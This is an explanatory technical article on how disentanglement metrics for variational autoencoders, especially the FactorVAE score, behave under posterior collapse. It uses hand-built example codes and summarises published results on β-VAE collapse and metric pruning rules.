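# Disentanglement metrics and how they fail: why a collapsed variational autoencoder can score well on IRS

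## Variational autoencoders, factors of variation and what disentangled means

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to describe data, usually images, with a short list of numbers, each standing for one independent property of the data. Ideally, for a red cube, one number would represent its colour and another its size, and changing the first would not affect the second. Many methods learn such descriptions without labels by training a neural network called a variational autoencoder. Researchers grade the results with numerical scores, of which five are common in the literature: the FactorVAE score, DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness), SAP (separated attribute predictability), MIG (the mutual information gap) and IRS (the interventional robustness score). These scores can rank the same models differently, and IRS can be high even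 when a model's numbers carry almost no information about the image.

### The factors behind an image

The independent properties that generate an image are its *factors of variation*, or factors. We write the $K$ factors of a data set as $g_1, \dots, g_K$, and each image corresponds to one value of each factor.

The MPI3D benchmark, for example, has seven factors of variation. Gondal and colleagues (2019), in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, put a small robot arm inside a closed black cage, mounted a 3D-printed object on its tip and photographed it with three cameras at different heights. The factors are the object's colour (six values), shape (six) and size (two), the camera height (three), the background colour (three) and the positions of the arm's two joints (40 each, spread over 180 degrees). The team recorded every combination, which gives 6 ×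 6 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 40 × 40 = 1,036,800 images. The paper gives the number of shapes as four but lists six, and only six gives this total.

The photographs come with two simulated versions that have the same seven factors. One is nearly indistinguishable from the photographs, and the other, the "toy" version, is deliberately crude. Gondal and colleagues tested whether a model could learn from easily produced synthetic images and then work on real ones. Across 270 trained models, the learned representations transferred poorly. The choice of method and settings transferred better. A configuration that did best on the toy images beat a randomly chosen one on the photographs 78% of the time.

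MPI3D is useful for scoring because every image is labelled with the values of all seven factors, and you can find another image that differs only in, say, background colour. The other common benchmarks also allow this, mostly because their images are computer-generated, but ordinary photo collections don't.

| Benchmark | Factors | Images | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 5 | 737,280 | White hearts, ellipses and squares on black |
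| Cars3D | 3 | 17,568 | Rendered car models from different angles |
| SmallNORB | 5 | 48,600 | Photographed toys under varying light and viewpoint |
| Shapes3D | 6 | 480,000 | A simple object in a room with coloured floor and walls |
| MPI3D | 7 | 1,036,800 per version | A robot arm holding an object |

### Encoder, decoder and loss

A variational autoencoder (VAE) joins two neural networks and trains them together. The design comes from Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. The first network, the encoder, takes an image $x$ and outputs a mean $\mu_j(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2(x)$ for each of a small number of coordinates, often ten. Each coordinate $z_j$ is a *latent*, and the whole vector of latents is the *code*. The mean and variance describe a normal distribution, from which the model draws one value:

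$$z_j = \mu_j(x) + \sigma_j(x)\,\varepsilon_j, \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The second network, the decoder, receives these noisy draws and tries to rebuild the image from them.

So every image has a *mean code*, which is the vector of means, and a *sampled code*, which is the noisy draw. During training the decoder receives only the sampled code, but researchers usually compute the scores on the mean code. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) trained more than 14,000 models for *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* and found that, in many of them, the latents of the mean code depended on one another much more strongly than the latents of the sampled code did.

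Training lowers the following loss, averaged over all images:

$$L(x) = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\big)}_{\text{KL term}}$$

The reconstruction error is large when the decoder, given the sampled code, assigns the original image a low probability. The KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the encoder's output distribution for $x$ is from a fixed standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), called the prior. A latent with $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$ contributes zero. A latent with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 contributes ½(4 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61), or about 3.8 nats. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.

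The KL term also puts a ceiling on how much the code can hold. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, use a decomposition of its average over the data set:

$$\text{average KL} = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $I(x;z)$ is the mutual information between image and code, meaning how much knowing the sampled code reduces uncertainty about the image. The second part is the distance between $q(z)$, the distribution of sampled codes over the whole data set, and the prior $p(z)$. This distance cannot be negative, so the information in the code never exceeds the average KL term. Identifying one of ten equally likely factor values takes ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, so a VAE that transmits such a factor in full has an average KL term of at least 2.3 nats. Identifying one image among the 1,036,800 in a version of MPI3D takes about 13.9 nats.

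β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues proposed, changes one thing: it multiplies the KL term by a weight β. With β = 1 it is the ordinary VAE, and users who want disentanglement set β above 1. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, compared the two on images of a single blurry spot whose horizontal and vertical position varied. The ordinary VAE spread the two positions over four latents. With β = 150 the model used two.

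They explain this by treating the code as a narrow channel. When the permitted KL is small, the model keeps only the information that improves the reconstruction most. Because the encoder's noise is independent across latents, the model does best when it encodes factors of different importance in separate latents. They tested the first claim on dSprites with a simplified model that received the true factors, each with an adjustable amount of noise, and slowly raised the permitted KL. At 3.1 nats the reconstructions showed only the sprite's position. Scale appeared by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8.

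A larger β penalises both parts of the decomposition above more heavily, including $I(x;z)$, so the latents carry less information about the input and reconstructions get worse. If β is large enough, a latent can collapse, meaning that it has nearly the same distribution for every input.

Later models are designed to keep the pressure towards separate latents without the pressure to discard information. FactorVAE, from Kim and Mnih, adds a penalty on total correlation, a measure of the statistical dependence among the latents, and estimates it with an extra network. β-TCVAE, from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, penalises the same quantity but estimates it directly from each training batch. DIP-VAE, from Abhishek Kumar and colleagues, pushes the covariance matrix of the latents towards the identity, so that they are uncorrelated and have unit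 variance. Kim and Mnih point out that independence alone guarantees little, because an encoder that outputs the prior for every image has zero total correlation but its latents carry no information about the image.

FactorVAE is a model, while the FactorVAE score is a metric that can grade any model, including ones that are not VAEs. Kim and Mnih introduced both in the same paper. The results table of *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) lists FactorVAE as both a row and a column, so one cell gives the FactorVAE score of the FactorVAE model (0.152 on MPI3D). *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022), a review of the metrics, renamed the score "Z-min Variance" to avoid this confusion. Here "FactorVAE score" always means the metric.

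### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

Researchers don't agree on a single definition of "disentangled". Kim and Mnih use one that goes back to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in which a change in one latent corresponds to a change in one factor and leaves the other factors roughly unchanged. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, break the idea into separate properties, and their terms are the clearest available.

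- **Modularity**: each latent depends on at most one factor.
- **Compactness**: each factor sits in as few latents as possible, ideally one.
- **Explicitness**: a simple rule, such as a linear one, recovers the factor values from the code.

Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams arrived at nearly the same three properties in parallel and called them disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). They use "disentanglement" to mean only modularity, which often causes confusion.

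A code can easily have some of these properties and lack others. For example, if an object can face any direction from 0 to 360 degrees, one latent could hold the sine of the angle and another the cosine. Both latents depend only on the angle, so the code is modular. It is also explicit, but it is not compact, because one factor takes up two latents. Even so, it may well be better than storing the angle as a single number, which would put 359 degrees and 1 degree at opposite ends of the scale although the object looks almost identical at both.

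A code can be compact without being modular. If the six MPI3D colours are numbered 0 to 5, the two sizes are numbered 0 and 1, and $z_1$ = 2 × colour + size, then each factor is encoded in a single latent, and both factors share that latent. Both can in principle be recovered from $z_1$, but size depends on whether $z_1$ is odd or even, which no linear rule can determine, so the code is not explicit for size by Ridgeway and Mozer's standard. Explicitness in their sense depends on how hard a factor is to recover as well as on whether the code contains the information.

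A representation can be explicit without being modular. Suppose one latent holds the sum of the arm's two joint angles and another holds the first angle minus the second. Half the sum of the two latents gives the first angle exactly, and half their difference gives the second, but each latent depends on both joints. Conversely, a latent that is 0 for the first 20 positions of a joint and 1 for the remaining 20 is modular and compact but not explicit, because it loses most of the information about the joint's position.

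Modularity requires that a latent depend on *at most* one factor, so a latent that depends on no factor also meets the condition.

Researchers disagree about how much weight each property deserves. Ridgeway and Mozer define disentanglement by modularity and explicitness. They leave out compactness, partly because of the angle example and partly because forcing a network towards a minimal code can trap its training in poor solutions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) separate the factors in radio signals in *Factorized Disentangled Representation Learning for Interpretable Radio Frequency Fingerprint*. They call explicitness the basic necessity, because comparing factors and latents makes no sense without it, and modularity the most critical measure. They rank compactness last. In a β-VAE, one property can also improve while another gets worse. When Ridgeway and Mozer trained one on images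 of video-game characters, modularity rose with β and explicitness fell.

### Why the scores need known factors

All five scores compare the code with the true values of the factors, so they work only when those values are known. According to Chen and colleagues, there must also be reason to believe that the factors are themselves separate.

The loss alone cannot identify a disentangled representation. Suppose two latents follow independent standard normal distributions. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are also independent standard normals. A decoder that first undoes this mixing produces the same images from the mixed pair, so nobody can tell from the images which pair generated them. Locatello and colleagues proved a general version for any prior with independent latents. They showed that without further assumptions about the model and data, unsupervised learning cannot distinguish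 a disentangled representation from a completely entangled one. Practical models do make such assumptions, and the narrow-channel argument for β-VAE describes one. But in their experiments, Locatello and colleagues still could not reliably pick out the good models without the true factor values.

This is why the benchmarks and the scores remain in use. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) presents a method that is not a VAE but still reports the FactorVAE score and DCI on Cars3D, Shapes3D and MPI3D-toy. On MPI3D-toy, its FactorVAE score is 0.931 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.410 for the strongest VAE in the comparison. The scores are also used beyond picture benchmarks. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GDLAM*, learn a code for the actions in robot videos and evaluate it with modularity, MIG and DCI. They describe the evaluation as label-free because training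 uses no factor labels, but the evaluation relies on recorded robot actions in place of factors.

### Four codes to score by hand

The exact relation between factors and latents in a trained network is unknown, so a surprising score could come from the model or from the metric. Carbonneau and colleagues avoided this problem by writing codes directly as functions of the factors, without training a network. The four codes below follow the same approach and serve as examples for every metric.

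The data have K = 4 independent factors. Each takes ten values from −1 to 1, spaced 2/9 ≈ 0.22 apart. This gives 10,000 equally likely combinations, with one image for each. Each code has four latents, and the table gives their means.

| Code | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ | $z_4$ | Encoder variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, separate | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | $g_3$ | $g_4$ | small |
| B, mixed | $g_1+g_2$ | $g_1-g_2$ | $g_3+g_4$ | $g_3-g_4$ | small |
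| C, faint trace | $0.01\,g_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 1 |
| D, faint noise | noise | noise | noise | noise | about 1 |

"Small" means the encoder's standard deviation is well below the 0.22 gap, so the mean's value can still be identified from the sampled code. In code D, each of the four means is a random number with a standard deviation of 0.01, drawn once per image and unrelated to any factor. An image with factors (1.00, −0.56, 0.78, 0.11) has the mean code (1.00, −0.56, 0.78, 0.11) under A, (0.44, 1.56, 0.89, 0.67) under B, and (0.01, 0, 0, 0) under C. Under D it might have (0.004, −0.011, 0.007, −0.002).

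A user would want code A, which is modular, compact and explicit. To change only the third factor, the user moves $z_3$. Code B is a reasonable second choice. Simple arithmetic recovers code A from it, so it would work well for a program that only has to predict the factors. It is awkward for control, though, because raising $g_1$ alone requires raising $z_1$ and $z_2$ by the same amount.

Code C is close to worthless, although $z_1$ in its mean code follows $g_1$ perfectly, and multiplying it by 100 recovers the factor. But the decoder receives the sampled code, in which noise with a standard deviation of 1 hides a signal that never exceeds 0.01, and the other three factors are missing altogether. Code D contains none of the factors, however much it is scaled up. A decoder given either code would produce much the same blurred average image whatever the input.

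## What it means for a latent code to collapse

A latent has collapsed when the encoder gives it almost the same distribution for every image. In a trained VAE that distribution is the prior, because any other constant choice would add to the KL term and give the decoder no information. A whole code has collapsed when all of its latents have, as in codes C and D. Researchers usually call this KL collapse or posterior collapse, where "posterior" is the statistical name for the encoder's output distribution.

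Collapse is often partial, and *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker et al., 2019) defines it for a subset of the latents. Partial collapse can be harmless. The dSprites images have five factors, for example, so a ten-latent VAE can lose several latents and still encode all five. Collapse does harm when it also affects latents needed to encode a factor.

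Total collapse is always possible. If the encoder's output is pure noise, the decoder does best by producing the average image every time, and when it does, the encoder does best by matching the prior. Neither network can then improve alone, so the model can stay collapsed.

### Why a low KL term limits the sampled code

The identity that splits the average KL term into the information $I(x;z)$ and a distance from the prior takes one step of algebra to prove. For one image $x$ and one noisy draw $z$, the KL term averages the logarithm of $q(z|x)/p(z)$, where $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution and $p(z)$ the prior. Multiplying and dividing by $q(z)$ splits the logarithm in two:

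$$\ln\frac{q(z|x)}{p(z)} = \ln\frac{q(z|x)}{q(z)} + \ln\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}.$$

When we average both sides over all images and all draws, the first term on the right becomes the mutual information $I(x;z)$, by definition. The second term depends only on $z$, and picking a random image and then drawing its code gives a sample from $q(z)$. The average of this term is therefore the KL divergence of $q(z)$ from the prior, which cannot be negative.

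The sampled code depends on a factor only through the image, so it cannot hold more information about the factor than about the image. The average KL bounds the information about the image, so $I(g_k;z) \le I(x;z) \le$ average KL. Likewise, a single latent's samples cannot carry more information than that latent's share of the KL term.

Suppose code A's encoder has a standard deviation of 0.03. The average of $g_1^2$ over the ten values is 0.407, so each latent contributes ½(0.407 + 0.0009 − 1 + 7.01), or about 3.2 nats. Of these, 2.3 nats are information about the factor. The remaining 0.9 is the distance between the prior's bell curve and the distribution of $z_1$, which has ten narrow spikes.

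In code C three latents match the prior and contribute nothing. The first has variance 1 and mean $0.01\,g_1$, so only the squared mean is left in the formula:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.0001 \times 0.407 \approx 0.00002 \text{ nats}.$$

Code C has a KL term of about 0.00002 nats. Identifying the value of a ten-valued factor takes 2.3 nats, about 113,000 times as much, so no decoder can recover $g_1$ from a draw of this code. Code D has a KL term of 0.0002 nats, ten times that of code C, although its means are unrelated to the factors. The KL term reflects any dependence on the image, whether or not it helps to recover the factors.

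### Why the limit does not apply to the mean code

The derivation is about the noisy sample $z$. The mean code has no noise, so shrinking it removes no information. Suppose $z_1$ has mean $a\,g_1$ and variance 1, and let $a$ get smaller.

| Scale $a$ | KL term (nats) | Squared correlation of $g_1$ with the sampled latent | Squared correlation of $g_1$ with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 1 |
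| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 1 |
| 0.01 (code C) | 0.00002 | 0.00004 | 1 |

The mean contains the full 2.3 nats in every row. But the decoder receives only one draw per image, and it would have to average about 40,000 to tell $g_1 = 1$ from $g_1 = -1$ in code C with 98% accuracy.

Training does little to remove small variations left in the mean code of a collapsed VAE. The slope of the KL term with respect to a mean is the mean itself, so the pull towards zero is a hundred times weaker on a mean of 0.01 than on a mean of 1. The ordinary loss also doesn't depend on whether the leftover variation is random or follows a factor. Researchers usually compute the scores on the mean code, so a pattern too faint for the decoder to use can still affect a score.

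### Active and passive latents

Collapse happens in trained models. Bonheme and Grzes (2021), in *Be More Active!*, studied 9,000 VAEs released by Locatello and colleagues, covering five methods, six data sets, six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds for each combination. They sorted the latents by the variance that the encoder outputs. A latent is *passive*, or collapsed, if this variance stays close to 1 for all images, and *active* if it stays close to 0, each with a tolerance of 0.1. The rest are *mixed* and carry information about only some images.

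To check the sorting, they trained logistic regressions to predict the factors of dSprites from different groups of a β-VAE's latents. With sampled codes, the passive latents did no better than random guessing, as the KL limit requires. With mean codes, they did better than chance, and their accuracy rose with the regularisation strength. Passive and active latents together predicted the factors better than mixed and active latents did. The passive means were all close to zero and hardly varied, but the small variation they had depended partly on the factors.

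This explains why the latents of the mean code often depend on one another more than those of the sampled code. Locatello and colleagues encoded 10,000 images with each model, fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the codes and computed its total correlation. As β rose in β-VAE and β-TCVAE, the total correlation of the sampled code fell on every data set, while that of the mean code rose substantially. The mean code's total correlation also rose in FactorVAE, but less. One DIP-VAE variant, whose loss directly penalises correlations among the means, kept it low throughout.

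Passive latents can add to the total correlation of the mean code while adding almost nothing to that of the sampled code. For two normally distributed latents with correlation $\rho$, the total correlation is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$, which does not depend on their scale. Suppose the mean of a passive latent has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.9 with the mean of an active one. In the mean code, the pair adds 0.83 nats. In the sampled code, noise with a standard deviation of 1 cuts the correlation to about 0.009, and the pair adds 0.00004 nats. More regularisation makes more latents passive, so the two measurements move apart.

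Bonheme and Grzes confirmed this by leaving out the passive latents. The mean and sampled codes then had similar total correlations, so the active latents were about equally independent in both. The source of the leftover correlations is less clear. When they saved a β-VAE every 1,000 steps over 300,000 steps of training on dSprites, the correlations between passive and other latents kept changing and often reached high values. They think this is probably a by-product of how neural networks train. They advise removing passive latents before giving the mean code to any method that is sensitive to correlated or near-zero inputs.

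### A theorem for β above 1

How much regularisation does it take to collapse the whole code? Vu, Wan and Wei (2026), in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, prove that in one setting any β above 1 is enough. Everything in their model is linear and all noise is normally distributed. The data $x$ are a linear mixture of the factors plus noise. The encoder and decoder are

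$$z = Bx + \text{noise with covariance } S, \qquad \hat{x} = Az + \text{noise with covariance } N.$$

The matrix $B$ is the encoder gain, and $Bx$ is the mean code. Training fits all four matrices, including the decoder's full noise covariance $N$.

The proof follows what happens when each matrix is repeatedly set to its best value given the others. The formulas for $A$ and $N$ cancel out of the update for $B$, which leaves

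$$B_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\, S_{\text{new}}\, S_{\text{old}}^{-1}\, B_{\text{old}}.$$

After $n$ rounds, $B$ has been multiplied by $\beta^{-n}$, and the eigenvalues of $S$ never exceed 1, so $B$ shrinks to zero exponentially. At β = 4, four rounds divide $B$ by about 256. At β = 1.1, a hundredfold reduction takes about 48 rounds. In the limit, $A$ and $B$ are zero, $S$ is the identity matrix, and $N$ is the covariance of the data.

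Once $S$ is close to the identity, the update formula multiplies $B$ by roughly 1/β each round. The mean code $Bx$ then keeps its pattern but shrinks each time, which is how a code like C could arise. The mean code carries no information about the factors only in the limit, when $B$ is exactly zero.

Vu and colleagues checked the theorem in simulations with 100 observed dimensions, 10 latents and 5 factors. They trained with both the repeated updates from the proof and a standard gradient-based optimiser, running 50 trials from random starting points for each setting. With β above 1, both methods reliably ended in the collapsed state.

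A corollary states that SAP and MIG then fall to zero. Both scores compare, for each factor, the latent that is most strongly related to it with the runner-up. In the linear setting the relation between latent $i$ and factor $j$ depends on their squared correlation,

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\big(\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, g_j)\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(z_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(g_j)}.$$

As $B$ shrinks, the covariance goes to zero while the encoder's noise holds the variance of $z_i$ near 1, so all the correlations and the gaps between them vanish. In the simulations, SAP did fall to zero. MIG was considered unreliable with continuous factors, so it was replaced with a measure of the total information shared by matched latents and factors, which also fell to zero.

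The corollary applies only to the sampled code. In the mean code, the variance of $z_i$ contains no encoder noise, so multiplying $B$ by any constant scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor and leaves $S_{ij}$ unchanged. In code C, for example, the squared correlation between $z_1$ and $g_1$ is 0.00004 in the sampled code and 1 in the mean code. The corollary therefore does not guarantee that SAP and MIG, as usually computed, will detect a collapsed model.

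### When the decoder needs its latents

The theorem depends heavily on the decoder's freedom to learn $N$. The reconstruction error can never be lower than the uncertainty about the data that remains once the code is known, which is $H(x) - I(x;z)$, where $H(x)$ is the entropy of the data. A sufficiently flexible decoder reaches this minimum. Adding β times the KL identity gives the lowest possible loss for a given encoder:

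$$L = H(x) + (\beta - 1)\,I(x;z) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Each nat of information in the code lowers the reconstruction error by one nat and raises the KL term by β nats. When β is above 1, an empty code therefore gives the lowest loss. When β = 1, the loss is the same whether the code is full or empty. This argument does not assume linear networks. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that if a decoder can model the data without the code, the easiest way to improve the objective is to let the KL term go to zero.

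The decoder in the theorem can capture every correlation between the observed dimensions without any latents, by setting $N$ to the covariance of the data. Most VAEs used for disentanglement have decoders that treat the pixels as independent given the code, often with a fixed amount of noise per pixel. Without latents, such a decoder can only output the average image and cannot represent how the pixels of a sprite move together. One nat of code can therefore reduce the reconstruction error by far more than one nat.

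If the decoder's noise has a fixed variance $s^2$, we can calculate when a collapsed latent would lower the loss by carrying some information about the data. Suppose the data have variance $v$ along one direction, and the latent's mean follows that variation with a small standard deviation $a$. The best decoder response lowers the squared error by about $a^2v$, which reduces the reconstruction loss by about $a^2v/(2s^2)$, while the KL term adds $\beta a^2/2$. This weak signal therefore lowers the total loss, and tends to grow, only if $v > \beta s^2$.

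Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, derive the matching condition for the whole code. The collapsed state is stable when

$$\beta s^2 > \text{largest eigenvalue of the data covariance},$$

and this eigenvalue is the variance along the direction in which the data vary most. They tested the condition with β = 1 on grayscale CIFAR-10 photographs reduced to 8 × 8 pixels, where the largest eigenvalue is 23.78, and the KL term reached zero near $s^2$ = 23.78. They then fixed $s^2 = 1$ and trained a convolutional β-VAE on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The predicted threshold was β ≈ 22.15, and the model collapsed at about that value. With $s^2 = 0.1$ the same formula gives a threshold of about 221.

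Deep β-VAEs with fixed decoder noise do not collapse as readily as one might expect from the theorem. The β-VAE that Burgess and colleagues trained with β = 150 on images of a blurry spot still used two latents. The condition only shows that small changes cannot move the model out of the collapsed state, so a code that is already informative might survive beyond the threshold. The close agreement in the experiments suggests that this rarely mattered for these data.

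But a model can lose most of its information well below the threshold. The curve that Li and colleagues fitted to their Fashion-MNIST results has a KL term of about 3.8 nats at β = 1, 2.2 at β = 4 and 0.7 at β = 10. By β = 4, the sampled code could no longer fully encode one ten-valued factor.

The latents also tend to collapse one by one. Li (2026), in *Residual spectral instabilities in representation learning*, trained VAEs with four latents on eight-dimensional synthetic data while raising the decoder noise, and the number of active latents fell from four to zero in single steps. A collapsed latent can become active again if some structure that the active latents leave unexplained is strong enough relative to the decoder noise. In a linear VAE with β = 1, the collapsed latents stay collapsed if the decoder noise variance $s^2$ is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of the data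 covariance that no active latent covers. If the eigenvalues are 1, 0.90, 0.82 and 0.74, the four latents collapse in turn as $s^2$ rises past 0.74, 0.82, 0.90 and 1. Many practical models will therefore be partly collapsed, with some informative latents and some empty ones.

### The image experiments and the extra penalty

Vu and colleagues also trained deep convolutional β-VAEs with 15 latents on dSprites, Shapes3D and the real photographs of MPI3D, using eight values of β from 1 to 256 and ten random seeds. Their decoder treated the pixels as independent given the code, so the theorem does not strictly cover these models. SAP and MIG peaked at intermediate values of β and then declined, most strongly on MPI3D. If the theorem applied directly, every model with β of 4 or more would have collapsed completely. Vu and colleagues describe the decline as more gradual than in the linear case,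 which fits a decoder that depends on its latents.

Their remedy, the λβ-VAE, adds λ times the squared reconstruction error to the loss. In the linear setting this changes the update for $B$. Near collapse, the signal along a direction of variance $v$ is now multiplied in each round by

$$\frac{1 + 2\lambda v}{\beta}$$

where before it was multiplied by 1/β. With $v = 1$ and β = 32, setting λ = 16 gives 33/32, just enough to make the signal grow. The extra term works because the decoder cannot reduce it by learning a larger noise covariance.

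They first trained the image models for 150,000 steps without the penalty, then for another 50,000 steps with λ between 0 and 32, to test whether the penalty could restore information that a model had already lost. At large β, positive values of λ improved the reconstructions and raised SAP and MIG.

It is less clear that λ does anything that a smaller β would not. If the decoder has fixed Gaussian noise, the extra penalty is just more weight on the same squared error, and the model is equivalent to an ordinary β-VAE with

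$$\beta' = \frac{\beta}{1 + 2\lambda s^2}.$$

With $s^2 = 1$, a model with β = 64 and λ = 32 is equivalent to an ordinary VAE with β' ≈ 0.98. The equivalence is only approximate in the image experiments, where the decoder was not Gaussian, but an improvement at a fixed β may still largely reflect weaker regularisation. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that a code can keep information without being disentangled. Code B, for example, keeps all the information but mixes the factors in pairs.

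## The FactorVAE score: which latent stays still when one factor is fixed

Codes A and B contain the same information about the factors, so a measure of information alone cannot show which code separates them. One way to find out is to hold one factor constant across a batch of images, let the others vary, and see which latent stops varying. Higgins and colleagues based a score on this idea when they introduced β-VAE, and Kim and Mnih reworked it into the FactorVAE score.

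### The beta-VAE score

The beta-VAE score uses pairs of images that share the value of one factor but differ at random in everything else. The encoder maps each image to a mean code. Averaging the absolute difference between the two codes in each pair over many pairs gives a vector with one number per latent. A linear classifier learns to predict the fixed factor from these vectors, and the score is its accuracy on new ones. Locatello and colleagues average 64 pairs per vector, train a logistic regression on 10,000 vectors and test it on 5,000.

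In code A, two randomly drawn values of a factor differ by 0.73 on average. With $g_1$ fixed, the vector is therefore about (0, 0.73, 0.73, 0.73), and the classifier only has to find the position of the zero.

Kim and Mnih showed that a classifier can reach 100% accuracy even when one factor is missing from the code. Suppose $z_4$ in code A is 0 for every image. With $g_4$ fixed, the first three numbers are all about 0.73. With any other factor fixed, the number for that factor's latent is zero. The classifier can learn to predict $g_4$ when none of the three is zero, and it is then right every time. In general, a code that gives $m$ of the $K$ factors a latent each and drops the rest can reach an accuracy of $(m+1)/K$.

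A β-VAE that Kim and Mnih trained on dSprites used three latents, for horizontal position, vertical position and size, and ignored orientation. It still scored 100% on a test that left out shape.

The β-VAE score also depends on how long its linear classifier trains. Kim and Mnih found that the score for one fixed β-VAE kept improving with more training steps, and a single evaluation with 10,000 steps took about 30 minutes on a GPU. The classifier also doesn't need each factor to be encoded in a single latent. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) describes a code with three factors and three latents, in which each latent copies one of two factors with equal probability. This code had a β-VAE score of 0.9967.

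### Turning variances into votes

The FactorVAE score replaces the differences with variances and the trained classifier with a count. These are the steps, with the settings that Locatello and colleagues use:

1. Encode 10,000 random images and compute the variance $s_j^2$ of each latent's mean.
2. Discard every latent with $s_j^2$ below 0.05.
3. Choose a factor $k$ at random, fix it at a random value, and draw a batch of 64 images in which the other factors vary freely.
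4. For each remaining latent, divide its variance within the batch by $s_j^2$.
5. Note the latent with the smallest ratio,
$$j^* = \arg\min_j \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{batch}}(z_j)}{s_j^2}.$$
The pair $(j^*, k)$ is one vote.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat until there are 10,000 training votes. Each latent is then assigned the factor it appears with most often. For the test, 5,000 new batches go through the same steps, and the score is the share of batches in which the factor assigned to $j^*$ is the one held fixed.

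Because of the division in step 4, a latent's scale doesn't matter, since doubling a latent multiplies both variances by four. The majority vote doesn't require choosing an optimiser or training length, and Kim and Mnih's version runs in a few seconds.

Code A scores 1. With $g_1$ fixed, $z_1$ has zero variance in the batch and the other three latents keep a variance ratio of about 1, so the vote goes to $z_1$ every time.

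If code A loses $z_4$, the score falls to 0.75. In a batch with $g_4$ fixed, the three remaining latents all vary as usual. One of them has the smallest ratio by chance, and the majority vote maps that latent to its own factor, so the prediction is wrong. A code that encodes $m$ factors in a separate latent each and drops the rest scores $m/K$, for $m \geq 1$.

Code B scores 0.5. With $g_1$ fixed, $z_1 = g_1 + g_2$ and $z_2 = g_1 - g_2$ vary only through $g_2$, so both have a ratio of about 0.5, while $z_3$ and $z_4$ stay near 1. The latent with the smallest ratio is therefore $z_1$ or $z_2$. Fixing $g_2$ has the same effect, so when either latent is chosen, the fixed factor is equally likely to be $g_1$ or $g_2$, and the majority vote is right half the time. The same happens with the other pair.

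Trained models usually fall in between. On dSprites, which has five factors, Kim and Mnih's best setting of FactorVAE averaged about 0.82 and their best setting of β-VAE about 0.73. Both models captured position and size but did worse on orientation and shape. Across their models, the β-VAE score and the FactorVAE score had a rank correlation of only 0.44.

### Why latents with little variance have to go

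Without step 2, the division in step 4 would magnify any variation left in a collapsed latent. An exactly constant latent would give 0/0, which is undefined. A nearly constant one would give an ordinary-looking ratio, and its tiny variations would count as much as those of an active latent.

Code C shows why the discard rule matters. Its $z_1$ is $0.01\,g_1$, so with $g_1$ fixed the ratio is 0, as in code A. Suppose the other three means hold faint noise, as in code D, so that their ratios are defined. Without the discard rule, this code would score about 0.45, because the classifier would always identify $g_1$ and do a little worse than guessing among the other three factors. Yet no decoder could recover any factor from one of the code's samples.

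Kim and Mnih removed latents that had collapsed to the prior, but gave no numerical cut-off. Locatello and colleagues turned this into the variance threshold, and *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) also discards latents whose variance is below 0.05. In a VAE whose encoder variance is close to 1, a mean with variance 0.05 adds about 0.025 nats of KL, roughly 1% of the information needed to identify a ten-valued factor. So the rule removes only latents that the decoder could hardly use.

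Locatello and colleagues' library, disentanglement_lib, applies the rule differently from the paper's description. In a copy of the code on Hugging Face, the pruning function compares the square root of the variance with the threshold. A threshold of 0.05 therefore removes latents with a *standard deviation* below 0.05, which means a variance below 0.0025, a twentieth of the paper's figure. The default threshold is 0, which removes nothing, so the result depends on the researcher's configuration.

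No latent in code C or D is kept under either reading, because the largest standard deviation of any mean is about 0.006 in code C and 0.01 in code D.

### Exactly zero, and below chance

When no latents are left, there is no smallest ratio to base a vote on, so the library skips the voting and returns a score of exactly 0, as it does for codes C and D.

A score of 0 is lower than guessing. With $K$ factors, a classifier that guesses at random is right $1/K$ of the time, whatever the number of latents. That is 0.25 for the four codes, 0.2 for dSprites and about 0.143 for the seven factors of MPI3D. An uninformative code whose latents survive the threshold scores near this level because its votes are random. A score of exactly 0 is therefore a sign that the procedure stopped before the vote.

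Tonnaer's thesis, which takes its standard metrics from disentanglement_lib, reports a likely example. On the Square data set, the CC-VAE model had a FactorVAE score of 0.000 with a standard deviation of 0.000 over ten runs. Random votes would not give zero in all ten runs. The model's beta-VAE score was 0.508, about what guessing between two factors gives, because that score has no discard rule.

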